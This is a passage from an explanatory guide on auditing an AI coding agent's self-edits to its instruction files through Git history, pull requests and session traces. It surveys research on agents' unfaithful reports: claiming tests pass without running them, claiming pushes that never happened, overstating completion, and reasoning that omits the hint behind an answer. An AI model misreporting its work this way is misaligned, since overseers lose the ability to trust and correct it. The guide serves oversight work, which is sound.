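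Two options shorten the search. Naming files after a double dash limits it to commits that changed those files. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues saw the AGENTS.md in neomjs/neo change 49 times in 19 days, but even searching all those changes would take only about six tests. The search can miss the real cause if it is in a file the overseer left out. With `--first-parent`, Git tests the result of each merge and skips the commits inside the merged branch, some of which may never have worked.

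| Command | When to use it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| `git log -S` | The overseer knows an exact phrase | Earlier wordings don't appear |
| `git log -L` | The overseer wants every version of a passage | It stops where the text came from another file |
| `git blame` | The overseer wants the latest commit for each line in a passage | It reports whoever moved or reformatted the line |
| `git bisect run` | The overseer knows the behaviour but not the words | One wrong test result leads to an unrelated commit |

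### When the history misleads

Andrew Hunt and David Thomas called this kind of digging software archaeology in 2002, and later researchers have given much attention to histories that mislead. Some of the trouble comes from how teams merge. The number in "Fix retry in payment client (#218)" refers to a pull request, and the project uses squash merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one. The main branch therefore has no record of the steps in between. GitHub keeps the original commits available under the pull request's number, so the overseer can fetch and search them:

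```
$ git fetch origin pull/218/head
$ git log --oneline -S"after 60 seconds" FETCH_HEAD
e83b0d7 Limit test runs to 60 seconds
```

The agent had made the harness edit in a separate commit with a title that described it, but the merged commit's title described only the bug fix. If the agent had first tried 300 seconds in another commit on the branch, the branch's history would show that attempt too. A number in brackets after a commit's title and a diff that seems too large for one step together suggest a squash merge.

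Other commits mix unrelated work from the start. Software researchers, following Kim Herzig and Andreas Zeller, call these tangled changes. The usual remedy is to list the files the commit touched and decide which belong together:

```
$ git show --stat --oneline 9b7e3f1
9b7e3f1 Fix retry in payment client (#218)
 CLAUDE.md             |  1 +
 src/payments/retry.py | 14 +++++++++-----
 tests/test_retry.py   | 22 ++++++++++++++++++++++
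```

The rest of a commit can be useful evidence of why a harness edit was made. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues describe a commit in the project eclipse-rdf4j that repaired an unreliable test and also told the agent, in AGENTS.md, how to handle unreliable tests. Separating the two edits would remove the best clue to why the second was made. In the 60-second example, the same pull request added tests for the retry code. One of them may have hung, or may have been slow and failing, so the overseer knows to run those tests first.

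Rebasing a branch copies its commits onto a new starting point and gives every copy a new identifier, so an identifier that the agent wrote in its notes in June may no longer match any commit. Git normally keeps the original author date but sets a new committer date. A run of commits whose committer dates fall within the same minute, long after their author dates, is therefore a strong sign of rebasing. `git log --format='%h %ad %cd'` prints both dates. When comparing a commit with session logs, the overseer should start from the author date, though anyone can set it by hand. *The promises and perils of mining git* (Bird et al., 2009) covers rewritten history, and Robbes and colleagues consider its warnings still relevant to repositories where agents work.

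The hardest case is a commit that regenerates the whole file. Some prompt-optimising systems rewrite the full text every round, and people do something similar when an instruction file becomes hard to manage. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% were lost in commits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. The median commit of this kind removed 52 instructions and added 12. After a rewrite, `git blame` may attribute nearly every line to that one commit, including rules that had been in the file for months in slightly different words.

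If the overseer runs blame on the whole file and one commit accounts for almost every line, that commit either created the file or rewrote it. An incomplete copy of the repository can give the same result, because blame assigns all older lines to the earliest commit available. Blame marks that commit with a caret, and `git fetch --unshallow` downloads the missing history.

To trace a rule back through a rewrite, the overseer has to match new rules to old ones by similarity. Git has no command that does this for reworded sentences. Tools such as CodeShovel reconstruct the history of a single method in a program, but an instruction file has no methods. Chakrabarti's procedure looks first for identical instructions, then for ones that match after normalisation, then for ones that score at least 70 on a similarity measure. On 50 pairs of versions that had been matched by hand, every match it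 made was correct, and it found 93.3% of the true ones. That is good enough for one rewrite, but if the same rate held for each of five regenerations in a row, the chance of following a rule through all of them would be about 71%. A system that regenerates its prompt every round would do better to give each rule a permanent label.

### Causes outside the repository

Sometimes no search finds the text because it was never committed. Robbes and colleagues estimate that in 20% of projects with agent instructions or settings, Git is set to ignore all of those files. Some developers keep them in a separate repository for personal settings. `git check-ignore -v CLAUDE.md` shows whether a rule excludes the file, and a text search of the user's home directory covers the notes that Claude Code saves there. Without a version history, the file's modification date shows only when it was last changed.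 Backups may narrow down when the line first appeared.

The cause may also be an update to the harness software. Claude Code's source is not public, so an overseer can trace a change in its built-in instructions to a release but not to a commit. The search is often short because these instructions change in bursts. Paixão and colleagues compared 1,867 pairs of consecutive releases and found a change in an instruction or tool in 29% of them. For each agent, five to ten releases accounted for half of the text edited. The overseer can see whether the vendor introduced the behaviour by comparing requests captured from the releases installed just before and after it began.

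If the harness is open source, the overseer can continue from the release to the commit, but tracing changed lines may not be enough to find it. A commit can switch the harness to a different prompt file without editing either file. The text may also come from another software package, or a setting may decide whether the harness sends it. Paixão and colleagues expected the SZZ method, which looks up the commits that last edited the changed lines, to miss such cases. They instead gave an AI agent the requests from two releases, a list of the differences and the Git history, and asked it to name the commits responsible. A separate program checked that each commit lay between the two releases.

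Two reviewers judged 795 of the 798 links in a sample to be correct, and the agent found at least one correct source for all but two of the changes. This is strong evidence that an agent can trace changes to their sources, at least when it only has to search the commits between two releases. An overseer who doesn't know when a behaviour began has a harder problem, and could use captured requests or bisection to narrow the range before asking an agent to read the code.

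If the harness downloads its prompt from a server, the prompt's text may not be in the repository or the installed release. Only the server's operator, or someone who had already been saving requests, could say when it changed. A change in the model could also explain the behaviour, since Robbes and colleagues warn that operators can alter a hosted model without announcing it. An overseer who saves one request a day, along with the harness version and the reported model name, can at least tell a changed prompt from a changed model later.

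When the search ends at a commit, the overseer can also recover the instructions the agent was working under at the time. Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, plan to do this for thousands of commits by retrieving the instruction file as it stood at each one. For the 60-second rule, `git show e83b0d7^:CLAUDE.md` prints the file as it was just before the agent added the line. If the file already had a rule about slow tests or keeping costs down, that would be a constraint the agent may never have mentioned. The command prints only that file, so the overseer has to retrieve any files it imported in the same way.

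## What commit messages, pull requests and issues preserve

The overseer now has the commit that introduced the 60-second rule and the number of the pull request that merged it into the main branch. The next step is to read what anyone wrote about the change. Most of the evidence on how much such records tend to contain comes from projects run by people. In the closest study so far, researchers found the goal of a change in nearly every commit message, but the need behind it in only about one in six.

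### Developers ask why and often can't find out

For *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers asked 179 professional developers at Microsoft which hard questions about code they had recently had. They grouped the answers into 94 distinct questions in 21 categories, the largest of which was rationale, with 42 reports. Fifteen developers had wondered why code wasn't done some other way, 14 why it was done this way, nine whether it was intentional, accidental or a hack, and four how it had ever worked. The most reported rationale question was therefore about rejected alternatives, which developers seldom record. The answers come from one company and from memory, so they don't show how often each question arises.

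Ko, DeLine and Venolia observed 17 Microsoft developers at work for *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* and noted what information they looked for. Why code was written a particular way was among the questions the developers most often had to leave until later, and often the only people who knew the answer were unavailable coworkers. Developers trying to explain a failure rarely considered more than one hypothesis at a time, and they could tell whether it was right only in hindsight. An overseer with three plausible reasons for one line of code could likewise settle on the first that fits.

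Developers who work out the reason for a change may not write it down. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine ran two surveys and eleven interviews, and found that developers put great effort into recovering knowledge from code and teammates but then kept it only in their heads, so the next person has to start again. Most developers who spoke to Al Safwan and Servant looked for the rationale of a commit several times a week or more, and hard cases took them over 20 minutes. They had the most trouble finding side effects and alternatives. Formal schemes for recording reasons have mostly fallen out of use, so anyone looking for a reason depends on whatever people wrote as they worked.

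### What commit messages contain

In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) labelled 1,597 messages from five popular Java projects (Spring Boot, Apache Dubbo, OkHttp, JUnit 4 and Retrofit) by whether they included what changed and why. On average, 56% of a project's messages had both, 28% lacked the "why", 12% lacked the "what", and the rest had neither. The share with both ranged from 42% to 82% across the five projects. Most projects probably do worse, since they cite an earlier survey of over 23,000 open-source projects in which about 14% of messages were empty and 66% had only a few words.

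Even the 56% is generous, because the team counted a link to an issue or pull request as a "why" and accepted messages without a reason if the reason seemed obvious, as with a corrected typo. Of the 252 good messages they studied in detail, about a fifth gave no reason for the change. Some of these were for commits that edited only text files, such as a README. By that standard, a commit that only adds a line to AGENTS.md could count as well explained without giving any reason, although the line may affect every task the agent does afterwards.

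The most common kind of reason, found in 50 of the 252 messages, was a description of how an error occurred, such as how an unexpected character set from a faulty web server could crash the client. An overseer can test a claim like that. Another 39 messages described the improvement the change would bring. These claims are harder to check because they don't mention an earlier problem.

The highest figures come from Linux. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) studied commit messages for the out-of-memory killer, the part of Linux that picks a program to terminate when memory runs out. Three annotators labelled 2,234 sentences from 366 commits as decisions (the change itself), rationale (a reason or value judgement) or supporting facts (a description of the existing state). A sentence could have more than one label.

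One commit gave the out-of-memory killer its own limit on how fast it can write to the kernel log. The title of the commit message states the decision. The next sentence gives a supporting fact, that all kernel messages shared a single limit. The third gives the rationale, that the killer's messages shouldn't be held back because another part of the kernel is flooding the log, and the last restates the decision. An overseer could confirm the supporting fact by reading the old code, but could only agree or disagree with the rationale.

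Of these commits, 98.9% had at least one sentence of rationale, and on average about 61% of a message's sentences contained some. The researchers had chosen this component because they expected good messages, and Linux encourages contributors to explain their motivation. They also counted words like "fix" and "cleanup" as rationale, and kept every label that any of the three annotators gave. Only 49 sentences were labeled only as rationale. The result suggests that a strong norm can get almost everyone in a project to write some justification, but it doesn't mean that 98.9% of the messages explain why the change was needed.

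*CoMRAT* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) describes a tool that the same team built from these labels. The tool uses two classifiers to find decision and rationale sentences in the commit messages of any GitHub project. In four other Linux modules, it found rationale in 84.9% to 94.3% of commits. It can also check a single message and warn the author if fewer than half of the sentences contain rationale. That threshold is provisional, and only one researcher and five graduate students have evaluated the tool. It might still catch an agent's bare one-line messages. But because the classifiers learned from labels that count "fix" as rationale, a message could probably pass without stating a need. The tool also doesn't check whether a reason is true.

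### Where the other reasons are

Sun and colleagues looked for the missing reasons in other records. They took 63 commits from Tian's collection, 12 or 13 per project, and collected the related GitHub material: commit messages, issues, pull requests, review comments on particular lines, and comments in the changed code. Of the 339 documents they collected, 291 were relevant. Two annotators read the 2,602 sentences in them and marked those that expressed any of nine components of rationale. The nine come from Al Safwan and Servant's list of 15. Sun and colleagues left out five that version control already supplies and a sixth, benefits, that was too hard to distinguish from need.

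The table shows where the annotators found each component, as a number of commits out of 63.

| Component | In the commit message | Only in other records | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Need | 10 | 24 | 29 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 9 | 54 |
| Grounds for the selected alternative | 0 | 4 | 59 |
| Validation | 0 | 2 | 61 |
| Side effects | 0 | 2 | 61 |
| Maturity stage | 0 | 1 | 62 |
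| Constraints | 0 | 0 | 63 |
| Dependencies | 0 | 0 | 63 |

The commit messages alone give the goal of 60 commits and the need behind 10. Reading everything else as well raises the number with a known need to 34, but the need behind nearly half of all the commits is still unknown.

About two thirds of messages in these five projects contain a "why" by Tian and colleagues' standard, but Sun and colleagues found a need in only 16% of their sample. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Tian and colleagues accepted links, obvious reasons and statements of purpose, while Sun and colleagues counted a purpose, such as fixing a defect, as a goal rather than a need. If a project reports that most of its commit messages explain why, an overseer should ask which definition it used.

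Issues contained 39 of the 86 sentences that expressed a need, pull requests 28, and commit messages only 14. Issues also had 12 of the 20 sentences about alternatives. That makes sense, because people often open an issue to report a problem before anyone has changed the code. By the time developers write the commit message, they can assume colleagues have seen the report. Issues take longer to read, though, because those with any rationale averaged 36 sentences, only about a fifth of which expressed it. Only 3 of 68 sets of inline code comments contained any rationale.

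The OkHttp commit that dropped ALPN support shows how easily a reader who stops at the first suggestion can record the wrong alternative to a change. Two issues explained the need for the commit, and a comment above the changed class mentioned the Android bug. In one of the issues, someone suggested running a few lines of code early in the program as a workaround. The reply was that the application already did this, so the annotators didn't count it as an alternative. They did count a report from someone who had gone back to an older version of OkHttp and used the app for a while without trouble.

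The figures may be too optimistic for harness edits. Sun and colleagues excluded commits that changed no Java file, commits that mixed unrelated changes, and unusually large commits. These criteria would exclude a commit that only edits AGENTS.md, as well as one that combines a harness edit with a bug fix. In the combined commit, most of the discussion is likely to be about the bug.

### Using a language model to collect the reasons

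Labelling the 63 commits and writing reference summaries took the team about 83 hours. To automate this work, they built a tool called Argus, which runs in three steps:

1. It retrieves the documents connected with a commit and splits them into sentences. To find issues and pull requests, it looks for their numbers in the commit message and for mentions of the commit in discussions.
2. A language model labels each sentence as goal, need, alternatives or none of these. The prompt contains definitions, the diff, and two example commits with explained labels. Argus runs it three times and takes the majority result.
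3. The model writes a short summary of each component from the sentences with that label.

The team developed the prompts on 13 commits and tested the tool on the other 50. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the true labels that it finds. Argus assigned 164 correct labels and 155 wrong ones, and missed 12:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{164}{164+155} = 51.4\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{164}{164+12} = 93.2\%$$

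Someone reading the output would therefore see nearly every relevant sentence, but almost half of the labels would be wrong. The averages hide large differences between components:

| Component | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 105 | 32 | 5 | 76.6% | 95.5% |
| Need | 51 | 79 | 5 | 39.2% | 91.1% |
| Alternatives | 8 | 44 | 2 | 15.4% | 80.0% |

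Argus identifies the goal most reliably, but readers can usually get that from the commit message. About three in five of the sentences it labels as needs are mislabelled. If it finds no need, there probably isn't one in the documents it retrieved. It is a good first filter for an overseer who then reads the labelled sentences in context.

The summaries are riskier to rely on because they turn wrong labels into fluent explanations. Argus wrote a need for nine commits whose records contained none, and wrote alternatives for another nine whose records contained none. In an audit, an invented need is worse than a blank because an overseer who sees a blank knows to keep looking.

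Many of the wrong needs came from real problems unrelated to the change. One Spring Boot commit only removed an unnecessary package, but Argus took its need from an issue about missing log output. Argus could easily make the same error with the 60-second rule. The rule was added in a pull request titled "Fix retry in payment client", so most of the retrieved text would be about payments, and Argus might give the retry bug as the reason for the time limit. Giving Argus the original commit and its one-line diff would help, but the model would still have to identify which sentences were about that line.

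Argus uses o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 had a precision of 42.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 29.4%. Adapting the prompt to GPT-5.2 raised its precision to 52.4%, so the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. All three models are now well behind the best ones, and a current model might do better.

The team also asked 12 Java programmers to rate summaries of up to three commits each. In 83% of the 35 ratings, the programmers agreed that the summary helped them understand the reasons for the change, and in 86% they agreed that it could save effort. But they saw only the commit message, the diff and the summary, so they couldn't compare the summary with the original discussion. The study also had no comparison group without summaries and didn't measure whether the programmers understood the changes better. Several programmers wanted each summary to cite its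 sources. Argus already records which sentences it used, and an overseer would need to see them.

### Missing, wrong and dead links

Most information recorded outside the commit message is only as easy to find as the links to it. Git treats "#218" in a commit title as plain text, not as a link to a pull request or issue.

Sometimes nobody links a commit to the discussion behind it, so a search that follows only explicit references can make a well-discussed change look unexplained. Adrian Bachmann and colleagues drew attention to such missing links in 2010, in a study of bug reports and the commits that fixed them. Sun and colleagues looked for issue numbers in commits and commit identifiers in issues, but they acknowledge that they may still have missed some documents. They also left out chat, mailing lists and meetings, where someone may have explained the need for the 29 commits that had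 none recorded.

Other links lead to the wrong discussion. The team found 77 pull requests and 37 issues, but 41 of these 114 documents were mainly about a different change. An issue can mention a commit in passing, and a later pull request may cite the commit only as background. The overseer should check that a discussion is about the line in question before taking a reason from it.

Links can also stop working. Tian and colleagues report that some developers like links because they lead to the full discussion, while others warn that they go stale and the explanation is lost. In a sample of 271 good messages, 19 gave their reason only as a link. If a project moves to another hosting service and leaves its issues behind, those messages no longer give the reason for the change. A later team considered the contents of linked issues and pull requests when it cleaned Tian's dataset, according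 to *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (2024). An author can avoid the problem by stating in the message, in one sentence, why the change is needed and linking to the details.

For the 60-second rule, the overseer can search from both ends with GitHub's command-line tool:

```
$ gh pr view 218 --comments
$ gh api repos/{owner}/{repo}/pulls/218/comments
$ gh issue list --state all --search "test hangs created:<2026-06-12"
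```

The first command prints the pull request's description and general discussion. The second retrieves reviewers' comments on particular lines, which the first leaves out. The third searches for issues about hanging tests opened on or before the day of the commit, whether or not they were linked to it. Searching only for hanging tests favours one of the three rival explanations, so it's worth repeating the search with other words, such as "timeout", "slow" and "CI cost".

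### When there is no issue, reviewer or discussion

Suppose these searches find nothing. The pull request has a short description of the retry bug and no comments, and no issue mentions slow or hanging tests. The only text about the rule is the title of the agent's original commit, "Limit test runs to 60 seconds".

The human projects suggest that this outcome would be normal. Of the 63 commit messages, 53 didn't give the need for the change and none mentioned alternatives. An agent may write longer messages than a person would, but they won't necessarily be accurate. The overseer has the goal but not the need. The missing need doesn't show that the agent was hiding something, and it doesn't show that the change was harmless either, since the title fits all three explanations.

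In a human project, an issue is useful evidence for checking the author's explanation of a change, because it is usually written before the fix and often by someone else. A self-modification without an issue lacks this check as well as a place to state why the change was needed. If the agent notices the problem, makes the edit and writes both the commit message and the pull request description, all of the text comes from one source, and a longer description would not give the overseer independent support for the agent's explanation.

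The closest substitute for the issue is the session trace, the harness's own log of tool calls and results, which the model doesn't compose. Traces can be very long, however, so the overseer needs to know where to look. A good commit message would help with that. Using the Linux labels, the agent could have written:

```
Limit test runs to 60 seconds

tests/test_retry.py started at 14:02 and had printed nothing by 14:30.
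Stopping a stuck run leaves time to finish the rest of the task.
I did not look for the cause of the hang.
```

The title is the decision, the first sentence is a supporting fact, and the second is the rationale. The overseer learns from the last sentence that the agent did not explore an obvious alternative, repairing the test. The supporting fact matters most because it includes a file name and two times that the overseer can look up in the trace. If the trace shows a test that failed at 14:05, the message is wrong, and the overseer has a reason to suspect that the rule was hiding a failure.

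## How far agent-written explanations match the work

Agents mostly decide for themselves what to write about a change, and their explanations can lack a reason, misdescribe the diff or misreport the session. Researchers measured these problems separately in 2026 and found failure rates from under 2% to more than a third, depending largely on what they checked the explanations against.

### Whether the message gives a reason

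Most of the messages agents write about security fixes contain a reason, by the usual measure. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) collected 2,823 commit messages from 675 pull requests by five coding agents and rated 70.4% of them high quality. They used a classifier that Tian and colleagues had designed for human-written messages, which checks whether a message states both what changed and why. The classifier agreed with a human annotator on 93.2% of a sample of 339 messages.

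Agents often write worse commit messages for ordinary work. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, ran the same classifier on the commits in about 33,500 agent pull requests of all kinds. The table shows the share of messages that passed in each study, and its last column is an average over types of task.

| Agent | Security-related work | All types of task |
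|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69% | 68% |
| Cursor | 68% | 63% |
| Devin | 79% | 57% |
| GitHub Copilot | 71% | 41% |
| OpenAI Codex | 31% | 32% |

Both datasets end in August 2025, so the agents they cover are well behind current ones and the ranking may no longer hold. The gap between the columns is still a reason not to apply the 70.4% to other kinds of change. For bug fixes, the kind of work that introduced the 60-second rule, Copilot's rate was 38% and Codex's was 22%.

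The classifier also accepts weak explanations, because it was trained on labels that count even a link as a "why". The closest evidence on harness edits comes from *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), which covers 277 changes to skills, the packaged instructions that agents load for particular tasks. Of the commit messages, 76.2% stated an objective but only 15.2% stated why the change was necessary. Sun and colleagues found a stated need in a similar share of human commits, 16%.

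Other studies score messages by similarity, which is even less informative about reasons. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, drew samples from 33,596 agent and 6,618 human pull requests. To score a message $m$ for a diff $d$, they had a language model write its own message $g(d)$ from the diff alone. They then converted both messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, written $e$ below, and measured how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

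$$\text{score}(m,d) = \cos\big(e(m),\, e(g(d))\big)$$

Agents had a median score of 0.72 and humans 0.68. Since $g$ generates its message from the diff alone, a message scores best when it restates the diff. For the 60-second rule, the generated message would be something like "Add 60-second limit to test runs", and the agent's title alone, "Limit test runs to 60 seconds", would almost match it. A message that also described a test hanging at 14:02 would probably score lower, because the diff doesn't record that event.

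Pham and Ghaleb compared pull request descriptions with the commit messages in the same pull request and found slightly higher agreement for humans (0.88) than for agents (0.86). This measures whether the two texts agree, so an agent that repeated the same wrong reason in both would score well. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared descriptions directly with diffs and got averages of 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for humans on one standard measure. Half of the scores in each group fell within a range of about 0.06, which leaves little room to tell a good explanation from a poor one.

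A commit message can give a reason that nobody had in mind. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) describes a tool that writes commit messages from the diff alone and fills in the most plausible intention, then tries to improve the result with linked issues. Without a linked issue, the reason remains a guess. A coding agent can draw on its whole session, but *Lore* (2026) argues that its commit message is still typically a summary of the diff. The classifier would count "Limit test runs to 60 seconds to avoid hangs" as giving a reason, but anyone could have written that message after reading the changed line.

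Pull request review does little to improve agents' explanations. In the security study, 45.6% of the high-quality messages belonged to accepted pull requests, compared with 58.0% of the other messages. Rahman and colleagues found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of pull requests, so in most cases nobody asked in writing for a better explanation.

### Whether the message matches the diff

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the titles and descriptions of 23,247 agent pull requests with the changes in them. They gave each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

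$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

The scope term $s_s$ is high if the length of the description suits the amount of code that changed, the file term $s_f$ if the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, did change, and the task term $s_t$ if its wording suits the type of task. The team labelled 600 pull requests by hand and chose 0.61 as the threshold because it best reproduced those labels. Only 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, scored below it.

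The true rate is probably higher. On the hand-labelled pull requests, 74.2% of those the score flagged were really inconsistent, but it found only 54.8% of the inconsistent ones. If both figures held for the whole dataset, the number of inconsistent pull requests would be about

$$406 \times \frac{0.742}{0.548} \approx 550$$

or 2.4%. This is a rough correction, because the team chose the 600 to cover the range of scores and not purely at random. The labels were also strict, in that a partly accurate description counted as consistent.

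An overseer tracing a harness edit mostly reads merged pull requests, where the problem is rarer. Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, so flagged ones make up only 0.6% of those merged. Some of the flagged pull requests that were not merged were probably unfinished, since the warning signs Gong and colleagues list include a "[WIP]" marker and a statement that the agent is starting work.

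The team also sorted 432 wholly or partly inaccurate descriptions by type. The largest group, 45.4%, described changes that were not in the diff. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or generic text. An overseer can catch an invented change fairly easily by checking the diff for it. Omissions are more dangerous for harness edits, since a reader who trusts the description has no reason to look for changes it leaves out.

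"Fix retry in payment client" is an omission of this kind because it doesn't mention the extra line in CLAUDE.md. The score would almost certainly miss it, since the retry code did change and one line hardly affects the size of the pull request. The file term checks only whether the files in the description changed, so it doesn't detect changed files that the description leaves out.

More detailed comparisons find more disagreement. In the study of agent skills, a commit message described, on average, 63.4% of the kinds of change in its patch, and 59.8% of the kinds described in messages had no match in the patch. Some mismatches may come from how the researchers sorted edits into such fine categories, so 59.8% isn't a rate of false statements. Still, the result suggests that the 1.7% includes only the most obvious failures.

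Even a description that matches the diff perfectly, like the title of the agent's original commit, can leave the reason open.

### Whether the report matches the session

A session trace allows a stricter test because it records what the agent did as well as what it changed. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' reports with their actions in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls. They treated the agent's final message as its report, split it into claims with the help of a language model, and matched each claim to at most one logged action. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to.

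On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven (mean omission 0.906). Much of this is ordinary brevity, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But the rest was also hard to infer from the reports. A model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log scored 0.202, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions whose code developers later corrected than in other sessions. An incomplete report is therefore normal and not much of a warning sign. It can easily leave out the test run that prompted a harness edit.

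The researchers then asked whether reports follow what the agent planned or what it did. They translated the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ into sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing. If LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, the log's divergence from the plan and the report's leaning toward the plan are

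$$\text{Div} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}, \qquad \text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P) - \text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Rep is positive if the report fits the plan better than it fits the log. Its median was zero across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, so reports did not generally fit the plan better. But Rep rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and where agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work. Similarly, an agent that planned to find out why a test was hanging, but only added a time limit, might report that it had dealt with the hang.

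Part of this trend is built into the measure. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so Rep can't be positive. The measure doesn't force the positive values at high divergence, but they could partly reflect how the researchers classified actions. If an agent edits a file with a shell command, the researchers might classify the action as executing in the log but as editing in the plan and the report. An accurate report would then appear to follow the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't claim that the drift shows intent or that the reports are wrong about outcomes. The drift gives an overseer good reason to check the log for any step that appears in both the plan and the report.

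The researchers' attempt to count false claims failed. Where simple rules couldn't match a claim to the log, a language model judged whether the log supported it. The researchers then labeled 99 of these claims by hand without looking at the model's verdicts.

| Human verdict | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 67% of the claims, but only 36% passed the human check. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The model had estimated that 35.3% of all claims lacked support, and the researchers concluded only that this figure was too low. One claim that failed the human check was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through test files but never run a test. Another agent reported pushing its changes to the server, although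 its log contained no push.

Human annotation gives a firmer estimate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection against the preceding records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They didn't classify a claim as false or unsupported merely because the agent had run no test.

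The team also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69.3% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The edit was real, so comparing the report with the diff would not have revealed a problem. But each piece of SQL began with a comment, which caused the routine to discard it, and the user got the same errors as before.

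Yang and colleagues had more success with a model as judge. Their detector looks for the kinds of error they had catalogued and must give evidence for each verdict. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. A model judge can therefore be useful, but it needs testing against human verdicts before anyone relies on it. The catalogue and the test reports came from the same collection, so the detector may do less well on reports from other sources.

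Agents' reports seem especially unreliable after long, repetitive work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running twelve models to review sets of files small enough for every model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though one distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as viewed. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file. If an agent justifies a harness edit by saying it reviewed all the failed sessions, the overseer should count how many it opened.

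Other experiments found fewer false reports. The agents in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls. A study with more than 500 steps confirmed only 13 overclaims. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations, and in 12 attempts, most never claimed to have finished the job after taking a shortcut. Those attempts used small repositories and one-line instructions, which may leave less room for false claims than a long session does.

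When agents' explanations are wrong, they mostly overstate what the agent accomplished. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs and found that the logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. An agent's statement that "I did not look for the cause of the hang" therefore deserves more trust than its statement that "the hang is fixed".

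An agent's report that its tests passed is weak evidence that its work is correct, even when the report is true. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software in stages and tested their own work. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with those tests passing also passed a hidden set of tests, and the figure fell to 24.5% when the previous stage had failed.

An overseer might skip the agent's report and have a new model explain the trace. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small model in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, and human raters judged 46% of the explanations unfaithful to the trace. When the model instead wrote only from a structured record, in which every entry had to point to an action or observation in the trace, raters found all 32 explanations at least partly faithful. The tasks were question answering, not coding, but an overseer can still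 require every sentence of an explanation to cite a line of the trace.

### What the model's written reasoning adds

Some traces also contain the model's chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working out what to do. There is good evidence that this text can leave out what decided the outcome, although it looks like the best record of a reason because the model writes it before the edit and not for a reviewer.

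A common test adds a hint to a question and compares the model's answers with and without it. If the answer changes, the hint must have influenced it, and researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models usually chose the hinted answer and justified it, but almost never mentioned the hint. In one, the hint gave the answer as 4, and the model worked backwards to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce it. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and still reach the right answer without correcting them in writing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that models trained to reason disclose their use of a hint less than 20% of the time.

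*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests that the steps a model writes down may not match how it reached its answer, because training rewards a correct answer whether or not the model followed those steps. The same could happen with a harness edit. If the agent's instructions told it to keep computing costs low, that could have led it to write the 60-second rule even if its reasoning discussed only hanging tests.

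The reason to read an agent's reasoning anyway is that some tasks are too hard to do without reasoning. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but a long repair depends on intermediate results that it has to keep somewhere. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

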